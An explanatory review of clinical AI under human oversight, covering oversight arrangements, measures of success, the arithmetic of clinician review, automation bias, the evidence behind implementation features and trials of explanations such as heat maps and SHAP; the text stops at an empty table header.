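# What makes clinical AI work under human oversight: implementation features and the evidence for them

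## What is clinical AI under human oversight, and what counts as success?

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning or a language model to produce a finding, risk score, draft or recommendation about a patient's care. Hospitals commonly pair it with human oversight, meaning any arrangement in which a qualified person can check, change, reject or stop what the software does. The pairing goes back to early clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice while the clinician decides. The builders of programs such as MYCIN wrote medical knowledge into explicit rules by hand. Aldosari (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, attributes these programs' limited impact to the difficulty of maintaining and extending such rules. Current systems learn patterns from data instead, which makes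 them more adaptable and often harder for a doctor to inspect.

Three kinds of system recur in the research. The first is image-reading software, which detects possible abnormalities in scans, slides and photographs. In breast screening, it marks suspicious regions on a mammogram, and the radiologist examines them along with the rest of the image before deciding. *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Olawade, Plabon and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement verification. The second is risk alerts, which come from models that use vital signs, laboratory results and the rest of the record to estimate how likely a patient is to deteriorate or develop a particular condition.

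Language models write summaries, draft notes, draft replies to patients' messages, or advice on diagnosis and treatment. The clinician edits, accepts or discards the text. Checking a draft differs from checking a score because a draft can contain an unsupported statement or omit something important, with nothing on the screen to flag either problem.

### From patient data to decision

An alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, is one example of clinical AI under human oversight. A nurse records a temperature and a heart rate, and the laboratory posts blood results. The software reads these values from the electronic record, and the model uses them to estimate the probability of sepsis. If the probability reaches a threshold that someone at the hospital or the vendor chose, the software sends an alert. A clinician sees it, looks at the patient, and then dismisses the alert,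 orders tests or starts treatment.

People can intervene at several points along this path. Before launch, the hospital can run the model on live data and hide its output from those giving care, so that staff can compare predictions with what happened and estimate how many alerts a ward would receive. *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* (2026) describes three ways clinicians could in principle intervene once the system is live: changing a value the model uses, adjusting selected parameters inside the model, or acting on its output. The familiar form of oversight, in which a clinician accepts or rejects what appears on the screen, covers only the last of these. The review offers all three as conceptual frameworks, and most of the existing work it covers concerns retraining or simple overrides.

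That last step happens only when the model's score reaches the threshold and triggers an alert. If a patient with sepsis scores below it, clinicians have no alert to review, and detecting the sepsis depends on ordinary bedside care. A radiologist reading a mammogram can more easily catch what the software misses, because the whole image is there whether or not the software has marked anything on it.

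### Forms of oversight

Review of every output means that a person looks at each result before it affects care, which is what "human in the loop" usually means. In radiology, radiologists mostly do this by reviewing and editing AI output before it enters the patient's record, as *Clinical AI in Radiology* describes. Checking every output takes a lot of attention, and *Balancing Innovation and Control*, a discussion of European regulation, acknowledges that it is not always practical or necessary.

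Reviewing only flagged outputs saves some of that attention. The software handles most cases and sends a person only those that meet set criteria, such as low confidence or an unusual patient. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called "human on the loop", in which the software starts an action and staff check selected cases afterwards. One of its examples is a conversational system that contacts patients and passes some conversations to clinical staff. Safety here depends on the right cases reaching a person while a mistake can still be corrected, but an error the software makes with high confidence may never be flagged.

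Supervising the system as a whole means tracking how the software performs across many patients. A supervisor can notice that a model performs badly for one group of patients, which a doctor handling a single case has almost no chance of seeing. *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*, a diagram from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), places a "governance loop" alongside the clinical one; its tasks include defining appropriate uses, monitoring performance and deciding on retraining. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, calls for designated staff with the authority and technical means to adapt a system or switch it off, which is partly a legal duty.

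A hospital can use all of these at once, or it can use very little case-by-case review. For example, IDx-DR diagnoses diabetic eye disease autonomously, and Poursoltan and colleagues mention a Utah programme that lets AI models refill prescriptions.

### Measures of success

Researchers judge these deployments at four levels, ranging from clinicians' use of the software to patients' health. The first is adoption and trust, which covers whether clinicians use the system and what they think of it. The second is the accuracy of clinicians' decisions. The third is quality of care, or whether the right test or treatment reaches the patient in time. The fourth is patient outcomes, such as survival or complications. An improvement at one level often doesn't lead to an improvement at the next.

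Even among measures of adoption, users' opinions of a tool may not match how much they use it. *Human-centered design and evaluation of AI-empowered clinical decision support systems* (2023) reviewed 20 studies, many of them on satisfaction, usability, trust and workload. In one, hospital staff in Austria rated a tool for predicting delirium fairly well for usefulness and ease of use, but then seldom used it.

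Trust is also a poor measure of good decisions. Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is what a person does with a particular piece of advice, and a clinician who trusts a system more may just follow more of its mistakes. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, conclude that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. In an experiment outside medicine, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with the help of an AI that combined photographs and written specifications. Participants followed the advice more when the display showed that the two sources agreed. The researchers had arranged the cases so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was correct, and participants became no better at spotting errors.

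More accurate decisions may not change care much, or may change it in unplanned ways. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, AI assistance redirected CT use without reducing it. That would be a failure for a hospital that bought the tool to cut scanning, but might be a success for one that wanted the right patients to be scanned.

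Improving outcomes is even harder than changing care. A correct sepsis alert does not help the patient if the doctor has already started antibiotics, if no one is free to respond, or if the treatment comes too late to work. Poursoltan and colleagues therefore separate two questions that a hospital can easily confuse: whether the model predicts well on local patients, and whether the whole arrangement of alert, clinician and response improves outcomes. A silent run can answer the first question, but the second requires a comparison with care that lacks the arrangement, ideally by random assignment.

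They also describe a problem with monitoring accuracy after launch. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents the predicted deterioration, the prediction looks wrong, and the model's measured performance falls because the alert worked.

### The arithmetic of review

For the second of these measures, decision accuracy, simple arithmetic shows when a reviewer adds something. Suppose a decision has two possible answers, such as whether a scan shows a bleed. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is right, *a* the probability that clinicians follow it when it is right, and *o* the probability that they override it when it is wrong. The final decision is correct if the clinician follows right advice or overrides wrong advice, so:

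final accuracy = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*o*

The formula restates an identity from Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, who sort every decision by whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it. Take an AI that is right 90% of the time, and clinicians who follow right advice 95% of the time and override wrong advice 40% of the time. Over 1,000 cases the result is:

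| | AI right (900 cases) | AI wrong (100 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician follows | 855 correct | 60 wrong |
| Clinician overrides | 45 wrong | 40 correct |

The clinicians caught 40 errors and introduced 45, leaving 895 of 1,000 decisions correct. That is 89.5%, slightly below the 90% that the AI would have achieved alone. If they had overridden wrong advice 60% of the time, they would have caught 60 errors and still introduced 45, raising final accuracy to 91.5%.

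Review beats the AI alone when *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*o* > *p*. Subtracting *p*·*a* from both sides gives the condition:

(1 − *p*)·*o* > *p*·(1 − *a*)

Clinicians must catch more errors than they introduce by changing right answers. When *p* is 0.90 and *a* is 0.95, the break-even value of *o* is 0.45.

Human review is less likely to improve on the AI's accuracy as the AI gets better. If the AI is right 98% of the time and clinicians reject 5% of its right answers, they spoil 49 of every 1,000 decisions, which is more than they could gain by correcting all 20 of the AI's errors. Overriding at random doesn't help either. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI is right 70% of the time and a person follows 70% of its advice without being able to tell good advice from bad. Expected accuracy drops to 58%.

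The formula assumes that all errors are equally bad, which is rarely true in medicine. If the 40 caught errors were missed cancers and the 45 introduced ones were unnecessary repeat scans, many hospitals would gladly accept 89.5%. The formula also assumes that a clinician sees every output and that each case has a knowable right answer, and it leaves out the reviewer's time. Finally, it holds *a* and *o* fixed while *p* varies, although Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which people over-relied on highly capable automation and under-relied on weaker systems. A hospital that installs a better model therefore cannot assume that its staff will stay as alert as before.

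The restriction to two answers also matters because overriding a wrong "yes" automatically gives the right "no", whereas rejecting a wrong drug dose leaves many other wrong doses to choose from. Clinicians can also follow the AI's advice partway. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), participants chose from a grid of fluid volumes and doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Some picked a treatment one square away from a plan the AI had mentioned, and whether they did so depended on the quality of the advice. These nearby choices helped to preserve the quality of decisions when the advice was poor, but they would not show up in a count of "followed" and "overrode".

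Finally, the condition compares review with the AI working alone, whereas a hospital deciding whether to introduce a system usually wants to compare review with its clinicians working unaided. If they would be right 85% of the time by themselves, 89.5% is a clear gain. Beating both the clinicians and the AI is a much tougher standard. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

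### Appropriate reliance and automation bias

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, so that *a* and *o* are both high. Raees and Papangelis call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong, and it appears in the formula as a low *o*. Researchers in aviation described it first, and others later documented it in clinical decision support.

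The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the clearest figures, from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

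The formula gives a final accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced readers and 71% for the very experienced, using these rates and suggestions that are right 70% of the time, as in those 40 cases. The inexperienced readers would have been more accurate if they had accepted every suggestion, while the very experienced were barely more accurate than the suggestions alone. This shows how much final accuracy can depend on who is reviewing, though the calculation is rough because the scale has more than two categories and the researchers set the error rate of a simulated system.

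Clinicians' confidence gives little indication of whether the software is wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians reached the correct diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the software was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not track whether the software was right.

Hospital logs are similarly hard to interpret because they cannot show whether a clinician who agreed with the AI was persuaded by it or would have made the same decision anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore treats reliance as impossible to infer when the person's first judgment matches the advice. Overrides are also ambiguous, because the person may be the one who is wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues describe a study of software that extracted quality measures from hospital records, in which human error accounted for nearly half of the disagreements between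 the AI and the staff.

Reviews and guidelines propose many implementation features to improve on this. These features concern how a hospital designs, tests, introduces or runs a system, not how accurate its model is. Three come up most often. Explained recommendations show the clinician why the software produced an output, for example which factors counted most, in the hope of raising *a* and *o* together. Risk-graded testing and review means more checking, before and after launch, for systems whose errors could do more harm. Structured feedback collects clinicians' responses to outputs in a fixed form and passes them to people who must act on them, with the aim of raising *p* over time. *From image to insight*, a proposal for AI in heart ultrasound, combines features similar to all three: explanations that a clinician can explore, mandatory expert review of low-confidence cases, and a structured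 record of expert corrections.

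## Which features do reviews name, and what do those lists rest on?

Recent reviews of clinical AI broadly agree on the measures a hospital should adopt alongside the software. Olawade and colleagues recommend explanations of outputs, closer human control of riskier decisions, links to the electronic record, staff training, clinician feedback that refines the model, and clear rules on liability. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) mapped 140 empirical studies and counted the safeguards proposed in them. Explanation appeared in 24 studies, training in 14, and a way to contest or override the output in 11. Governance rules, records of when the AI influenced a decision, and monitoring after launch each appeared in six.

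The review *AI for IMPACTS Framework* (Jacob, 2025) condensed the evaluation criteria in 44 papers into seven headings, including workflow, accountability, training and transparency. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies of what health professionals think about explanation and "integrability", meaning how well a system fits their records and routine work.

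All four reviews name explanation (or the looser "transparency") and fit with records and workflow. Three also name training, clear responsibility and monitoring, which were outside the scope of the fourth, by Liu and colleagues. Only Olawade and colleagues make risk-graded checks and clinician feedback main recommendations, although *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare*, which proposes its own framework, also includes continuous feedback. Of the three features that this reference follows most closely, only explanation is named consistently. Agreement among reviews is weak evidence if they all repeat the same opinions, so it matters how anyone found out that a feature works.

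### Ways to test a feature

The most direct way to test a feature is to give clinicians the same AI on the same cases, with and without the feature, and randomly assign who sees which version. Suppose doctors diagnose 70% of cases correctly unaided, 80% with an AI that shows only its answer, and 80% with the same AI plus an explanation. The explanation has added nothing to the ten-point gain from the answer alone. If researchers leave out the answer-only group, they will find that "explainable AI" raised accuracy by ten points, and readers may well credit the explanation.

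The test also needs enough cases where the AI is wrong. An explanation that makes doctors follow the AI's advice more often, whether the advice is right or wrong, will look helpful in an experiment where the AI is rarely wrong.

A before-and-after comparison is easier to run. The hospital measures performance, adds the feature, and measures again. But the patients may also change between measurements, the vendor may update the model, or staff may get used to the system. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which clinicians' adherence to guidelines rose continuously over two weeks of using an AI. A feature added after the first week would have appeared to work even if it had no effect. Comparing the results with those of a second hospital that makes no change helps separate the feature's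 effect from other changes over time.

Researchers can also look for correlations across sites, such as whether hospitals that train their staff more get better results, but those hospitals may have more nurses or better record systems too. The last kind of evidence is opinion, which includes interviews, surveys and the judgment of expert authors. Clinicians can reliably report whether they opened a tool and what got in their way, but not whether it made their decisions more accurate, since they often never learn which decisions were wrong.

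These four kinds of evidence run roughly from strongest to weakest, though a before-and-after study with a good comparison hospital may be stronger evidence than a small laboratory experiment on invented patients. Some features are also hard to test with the strongest design. A rule about who is responsible for an AI covers a whole department, so a trial would have to randomise many departments or hospitals.

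Much of the research on clinical AI compares having the AI with not having it, so the results apply to the whole package rather than to any single feature. Jackson and colleagues looked for studies of at least 30 clinicians that had measured or varied some further factor, such as the clinician's experience or the design of the display. They examined 760 papers in full and kept 45. They rejected 209 because the researchers had not assessed any such factor, and 222 because too few people took part.

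### Does oversight beat both the AI and the clinician?

Olawade and colleagues make the boldest claim for the features taken together. They write that human-in-the-loop systems "outperform both fully automated AI systems and traditional clinician-only approaches" in accuracy, error reduction and efficiency, and they add under a table that the advantage is consistent. Outperforming both is the tougher of the two standards described earlier.

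The review's method cannot support a claim of that kind. The review drew on a search of four databases for work from 2018 to mid-2025, included theoretical frameworks alongside empirical studies, and grouped the material by theme. It states that it did not extract results in a standard form, pool them, benchmark performance or formally assess the quality of the studies. This is a reasonable way to map ideas, but the review does not report how many studies compared all three arrangements, or how many found that the team performed best.

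The review's citations do not supply the missing evidence. It cites five references for the claim that people and AI together outperform either alone. Judging by their titles, one is about people and AI diagnosing chest X-rays together, one is about workload in image reading, and the other three are a summary of regulatory frameworks, a paper on algorithmic fairness and an overview of AI in cancer imaging. The imaging row in the review's table of applications lists better accuracy than either party alone as a benefit. The four references for that row include the same regulatory summary and a study of radiographers' opinions in Ghana.

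The review's most striking figure is a cut in alarm burden of "up to 80 percent", with important events detected as well as before or better, and less burnout among staff. The first of two references given for this is a 2019 paper by Fernandes and colleagues on alarm fatigue, whose title describes it as algorithm development and validation. Such work can show that software filters out many alarms, but not what nurses and doctors did with the remaining alarms or whether their oversight added anything. The second, by Misurac and colleagues, is about burnout among clinicians who use AI to write their notes, not alarms. The table repeats the 80% figure with three different references: a book chapter and a review on remote monitoring, and a two-page article about keeping humans in the loop. None of the five references appears to be a trial of AI-filtered alarms on a ward.

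Olawade and colleagues cite sources that fit better for two other figures, though neither figure concerns patient care. The source for a 47.1% reduction in the work of screening research abstracts is an evaluation of an abstract-screening tool. The source for a 30 to 50% cut in the time needed to recruit patients to trials is a comparison of AI-assisted and standard prescreening in three cancer trials.

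The recommended features have even less evidence behind them. Olawade and colleagues list "evidence-based solutions" to the problems of implementation in a table, where several rows have only one reference. To address trust, they recommend explainable AI, pilot studies, liability rules and training in how far to trust the system, citing only one paper about opacity, accountability and liability. Later in the review, they list whether better explanation improves clinical decisions and patient outcomes as a question for future research.

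Clinicians overseeing AI may still do better than either alone in some settings, but in some clear cases they have not. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a 2026 meeting report, summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School on a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one measure of accuracy and 90% on another. Yet the radiologists were no more accurate on average with its help because, according to Rajpurkar's team, they gave its output too little weight.

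### What the 140 studies measured

Strong and colleagues worked more systematically. They screened 17,463 records from January 2015 to October 2025, and two reviewers extracted data from each included study. Of the 140 included studies, 88 concerned diagnosis, 26 treatment decisions, 20 screening and triage, and 11 administrative work such as coding and note-writing. Some studies fell into more than one group.

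In 121 of the 140 studies (86%), the researchers reported a positive result. Strong and colleagues warn against treating this as an estimate of how well human-AI collaboration works. "Positive" could mean higher accuracy, less time or greater acceptance by users, and a tiny benefit counted the same as a large one. The reviewers also did not assess the studies' risk of bias. Only 86 studies directly compared people working with and without AI, so at least 35 of the 121 positive results came from studies without that comparison.

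Strong and colleagues conclude that the benefits are most consistent in diagnosis, but the proportion of positive studies is nearly the same in diagnosis (85%), screening (85%), treatment (88%) and administration (82%). Diagnosis differs in the amount and kind of evidence. It has 67 direct comparisons, usually against a reference standard, and in 42 of them the same or several clinicians read cases with and without the AI. In 36 of the 67, the researchers also reported how the AI did alone. Only those 36 diagnostic studies could test whether AI with clinician oversight outperforms both the clinician alone and the AI alone, and Strong and colleagues do not report how many found that it did.

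Few studies measured patient outcomes. Even among the 26 studies of treatment decisions, where such measures are most expected, only four measured clinical outcomes in real care. One, a randomised trial of decision support for childhood asthma, tracked flare-ups. Another, of a sepsis alert, reported deaths, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Most diagnostic studies measured only accuracy, and few tested whether a better reading led to different treatment.

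Only 11 of the 140 studies focused on implementation, and they provide much of the evidence for visible leadership, early involvement of clinicians and smooth links to the health record. Training has somewhat more support. It was identified as a condition of success in 35 studies, and some studies that trained their users reported better diagnosis, particularly among novices.

### Pooled results for human-AI teams

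A meta-analysis can estimate how large an effect is, which a count of positive studies cannot. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the analysis of 106 experiments mentioned earlier. It covers many fields, with doctors, students and online workers among the participants, and includes only experiments that reported the performance of the human, the AI and the two together. It reports results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Teams outperformed humans alone by 0.64, a fairly large gain, but scored 0.23 below the better of the human or the AI alone.

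When humans outperformed the AI, the team beat humans alone by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed humans, the team fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. In sorting pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues think the likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to ignore the AI.

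This is awkward for hospitals because it suggests, as does the arithmetic of review, that having staff check the AI's work adds least where the AI is better than they are.

A later analysis, *Human-AI teaming in healthcare: 1 + 1 > 2?* (2025), pooled 52 studies in clinical settings. Strong and colleagues report that it found the same broad pattern: AI can improve clinicians' performance, but teams that outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone are uncommon, and results vary with the clinician's expertise and how the work is shared. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports from the same analysis that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one party finished and handed over to the other.

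The newest pooled evidence is on generative AI, such as language models, and again covers all fields. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to search for, screen and extract the studies, collecting 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Human-AI teams outperformed humans alone by 0.53. In the 171 effects that included the AI alone, teams scored 0.35 below the better of the human or the AI alone. Earlier pooled evidence also found a shortfall, with a different technology and almost entirely different studies.

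The two analyses had different findings on explanation. In the 2024 analysis, experiments that showed people an explanation did not have significantly better results than experiments that didn't, and the same was true of displaying the AI's confidence. In the 2026 analysis, explanation was associated with larger gains over humans working alone. Neither analysis tests explanation in the sense set out above, because both compare different experiments, which may also differ in their tasks, participants or AI. Correlations across sites have the same weakness. Vaccaro and colleagues call the 2026 result exploratory and ask for controlled experiments.

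### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians rate explanation highly when researchers ask them directly. In Liu and colleagues' review, health professionals mostly wanted to know why the AI had reached its conclusion about a particular patient, and cared less about how the model worked in general. They often mentioned heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the result, and lists of the factors behind a score. In a Greek study, medical students and practitioners rated the AI's reasoning as very important, especially when its diagnosis conflicted with their own. Clinicians also wanted software that worked inside the electronic record, was easy to use, and didn't send too many alerts.

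Seventeen of the 22 studies were qualitative, so they show what people say they value and why. The 22 studies cannot show that explanation and fit matter more than other features, because Liu and colleagues included only studies about one or the other. They chose these features because earlier reviews and surveys of clinicians named them as the most pressing influences on adoption, and choosing features this way tends to confirm the earlier lists.

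The headings in Jacob's framework also organise what other authors think a hospital should look at. The search targeted papers on how to assess AI tools, and the selection rules excluded evaluations of individual tools. The planned next step was validation by a panel of experts, which would add more opinion, though collected more systematically.

### What supports each feature

Jackson and colleagues' 45 studies come closest to direct tests. The factors that appeared most often were the clinician's expertise, explanation, whether the AI was right, and the clinician's prior attitude to AI. Explanation is the only one of these that a hospital or vendor can build into a system. It improved performance in five of the thirteen studies that measured its effect, made no difference in six and reduced performance in two. One or two studies examined each of the other features. The table gives the best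 evidence from these reviews for each feature.

| Feature | Best evidence in these reviews |
|---|---|
| Explanation | 13 studies of its effect on clinicians' performance, with split results |
| Showing how certain the AI is | Two studies, one of which found better diagnosis overall but worse when the AI signalled high certainty |
| Training | Reports of better results among trained users; two studies of knowledge about AI found no benefit or some harm |
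| Fit with records and workflow | Interviews and a few implementation studies |
| Clear responsibility, monitoring | Mostly proposals by study authors |
| Risk-graded checks, clinician feedback | Mostly reviewers' recommendations |

Most entries on most lists rest on opinion or on studies that tested an AI without isolating the effect of the listed feature. Later sections add trials and field studies that these reviews did not cover, and these strengthen the evidence for some features.

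There is still a good case for lists drawn from experience. In one study in Liu and colleagues' review, clinicians in rural China saw so many patients that they had little time to enter data, and some of the AI's recommendations called for equipment or medicines their clinics did not have. No randomised trial is needed to conclude that such advice will not help, and few hospitals would agree to test an AI with no one responsible for it.

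People can easily identify necessary conditions of this kind from experience because their absence is obvious. If a sepsis model has no link to the patient record, it gets no data, and everyone on the ward knows that it doesn't work. But the link does not make doctors respond well to the alerts, and a hospital that already has one gains nothing from seeing it listed.

Experience is a much worse way to find features whose harm users don't notice. Doctors who find an explanation convincing have no reason to complain about it, even when it has led them to accept a wrong answer. In three of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, clinicians accepted incorrect advice more often when the AI explained it.

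## Do explanations help clinicians use AI recommendations well?

An explanation can improve reliance only if it looks different to the clinician when the AI is wrong. If it is equally convincing whether the AI is right or wrong, clinicians will agree with the AI more often. That raises *a*, the rate at which they follow right advice, but lowers *o*, the rate at which they override wrong advice. The way the software produces the explanation partly determines which effect is larger.

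### How the main kinds work

A hypothetical 70-year-old man comes to an emergency department short of breath. He has a fever and a low oxygen level, but his white-cell count, which often rises during an infection, is normal. A model puts his probability of pneumonia at 55%, compared with an average of 20% among the department's breathless patients.

Feature attribution divides such a score among the model's inputs. The best-known method is SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, which writes the prediction as a sum:

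*f*(*x*) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's output for this patient, φ₀ is its average output over a reference group, and each remaining φ is the amount credited to one input. For a model with three inputs, the man's chart might read:

55% = 20% (average) + 15 (fever) + 25 (low oxygen) − 5 (normal white-cell count)

The credits come from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The software reveals the man's readings one at a time and records how much each one moves the prediction. For readings it has not yet revealed, it substitutes values from other patients and averages the results. Suppose the fever alone moves the prediction from 20% to 30%, low oxygen alone moves it to 40%, and the two together move it to 60%. The fever then adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes after the oxygen level, so its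 credit is 15. By the same reasoning, low oxygen adds 20 or 30 points and gets 25. The white-cell count takes off 5 points wherever it comes in the order. In general, the credit for input *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, and *v*(*S*) is the average prediction given only the inputs in *S*. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. A model with hundreds of inputs has too many orders to try, so software usually uses shortcuts or estimates.

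These numbers describe the model, not the man's illness. The 25 points for low oxygen don't mean that giving him oxygen would cut his risk of pneumonia by 25 points. The numbers also depend on the reference group. If everyone in it had a fever, the man's fever would add few points, although the prediction would still be 55%.

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map. An image-reading network turns the X-ray into many coarse grids, each showing where a visual pattern appears. A common method called Grad-CAM calculates how sensitive the pneumonia score is to each grid, adds the grids together using those sensitivities as weights, and lays the result over the X-ray in colour. On the man's X-ray, a red patch might cover the lower part of the right lung.

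Software can also show similar past cases. It might find five earlier patients with comparable readings and X-rays and report that three had pneumonia. Doctors are used to reasoning from earlier patients, but which cases they see depends on how the software measures similarity. Two X-rays may count as similar because the same portable machine took them.

Finally, a language model can write a rationale, for example, that the fever, low oxygen and shadowing at the base of the right lung suggest pneumonia, and that a normal white-cell count does not rule it out. The language model may have made the diagnosis itself or may be describing another model's output. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called AICare in kidney medicine and obstetrics. In AICare, one model estimates the patient's risk, and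 a separate language model turns the first model's main findings into a short clinical narrative.

### Why a plausible explanation may be wrong about the model

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed, and plausible if a clinician finds it medically sensible. An explanation can have one property without the other, and a clinician looking at a single case usually cannot tell when this happens.

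Heat maps show which part of an image influenced the score, but not what about it mattered. If the man's doctor sees a shadow under the red patch, she will probably assume that the shadow raised the score. But the patch may also cover a monitoring wire, and wires are more common on X-rays of very sick patients. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) call this missing information the interpretability gap, and warn that doctors fill it with whatever they expected to find, a form of confirmation bias. In photographs of skin, the misleading features can be rulers or a surgeon's ink marks.

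SHAP's numbers always add up to the prediction, but the software may calculate them by running the model on combinations of readings that no real patient has. The numbers then partly reflect how the model behaves on those unrealistic inputs. A language model's rationale is even less closely tied to its answer. The model generates the rationale as it generates any other text, so the factors it cites may not be the ones that determined the diagnosis, and a rationale for a wrong diagnosis can be just as fluent as one for a correct diagnosis.

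Researchers can test faithfulness to some extent. Chanda and colleagues scrambled the pixels that the heat map marked as important and measured how much the model's output changed. If scrambling them makes no difference, the heat map has marked the wrong pixels. They also built part of the explanation into the model, which first looks for recognised signs of melanoma, such as grey patterns or white lines, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. The list of signs therefore shows an actual step in the model's calculation, although how it recognised each sign remains hidden.

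### Experiments with and without explanations

In a 2023 randomised trial in *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes, in two cases unaided and in six with a model's predictions. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps with the predictions. Unaided accuracy was 73.0%. An ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them, but the margins of error around these gains overlap widely.

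In three of the six assisted cases, the researchers used a model they had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one such model, which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The heat maps revealed the flaw by highlighting irrelevant features such as low bone density. Even so, accuracy fell by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference could easily be due to chance, though the margin of error, from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better with heat maps, leaves room for a modest benefit. This is strong evidence against relying on heat maps to expose a biased model, because most of the loss in accuracy remained even when the flaw was visible on the screen.

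In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) compared "local" explanations, which pointed to the suspicious area of a chest X-ray, with "global" ones, which showed similar images from earlier patients. They recruited 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists according to Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?* Each physician read eight X-rays with a simulated assistant that performed about as well as experts, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*.

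The type of explanation affected physicians' diagnostic performance and their trust in the AI, even when they were unaware of the effect. Senior author Paul Yi explains in Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* that physicians tended to trust the AI's diagnosis more quickly with local explanations, whether or not it was right. A hospital that chose between the two types of explanation by asking its doctors would therefore miss some of the effects on their decisions.

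In a 2024 study, Chanda and colleagues asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles, first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, and then with the diagnosis plus an explanation that named the warning signs and outlined them on the image. Accuracy, with melanomas and moles weighted equally, was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the diagnosis and 73.2% with the explanation added. The 0.9-point gain from adding the explanation was too small to distinguish from chance.

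Agreement with the AI did rise with the explanation, from 77.1% to 79.5%. When the AI was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63.0% of the time without the explanation and 67.9% with it, so *o* in the earlier formula fell from 37% to about 32%. That drop may also be due to chance, but a safeguard should raise *o*.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, reported a better result. Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images while a camera tracked their eyes. Their accuracy was 79.9% when they saw only the AI's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw its explanation, a statistically significant gain of just under half a correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists and fell for 20.

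Since 2024, the researchers had made the AI more accurate, given the dermatologists fewer questions to answer, and shown only the explanation to which the software assigned the highest confidence. Any of these changes may have helped. However, the order was not randomised, and the dermatologists always saw an image with the plain AI first and with the explanation later, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the image twice. Chanda and colleagues think this is unlikely because doctors remember medical images poorly, but the studies they cite are of radiology images.

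The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map added. The table compares the four experiments that each tested the same AI with and without an explanation. The figures for Jabbour's trial come from applying the reported changes to the unaided accuracy of 73.0%.

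| Experiment | Clinicians | Accuracy with AI's answer only | Accuracy with explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|
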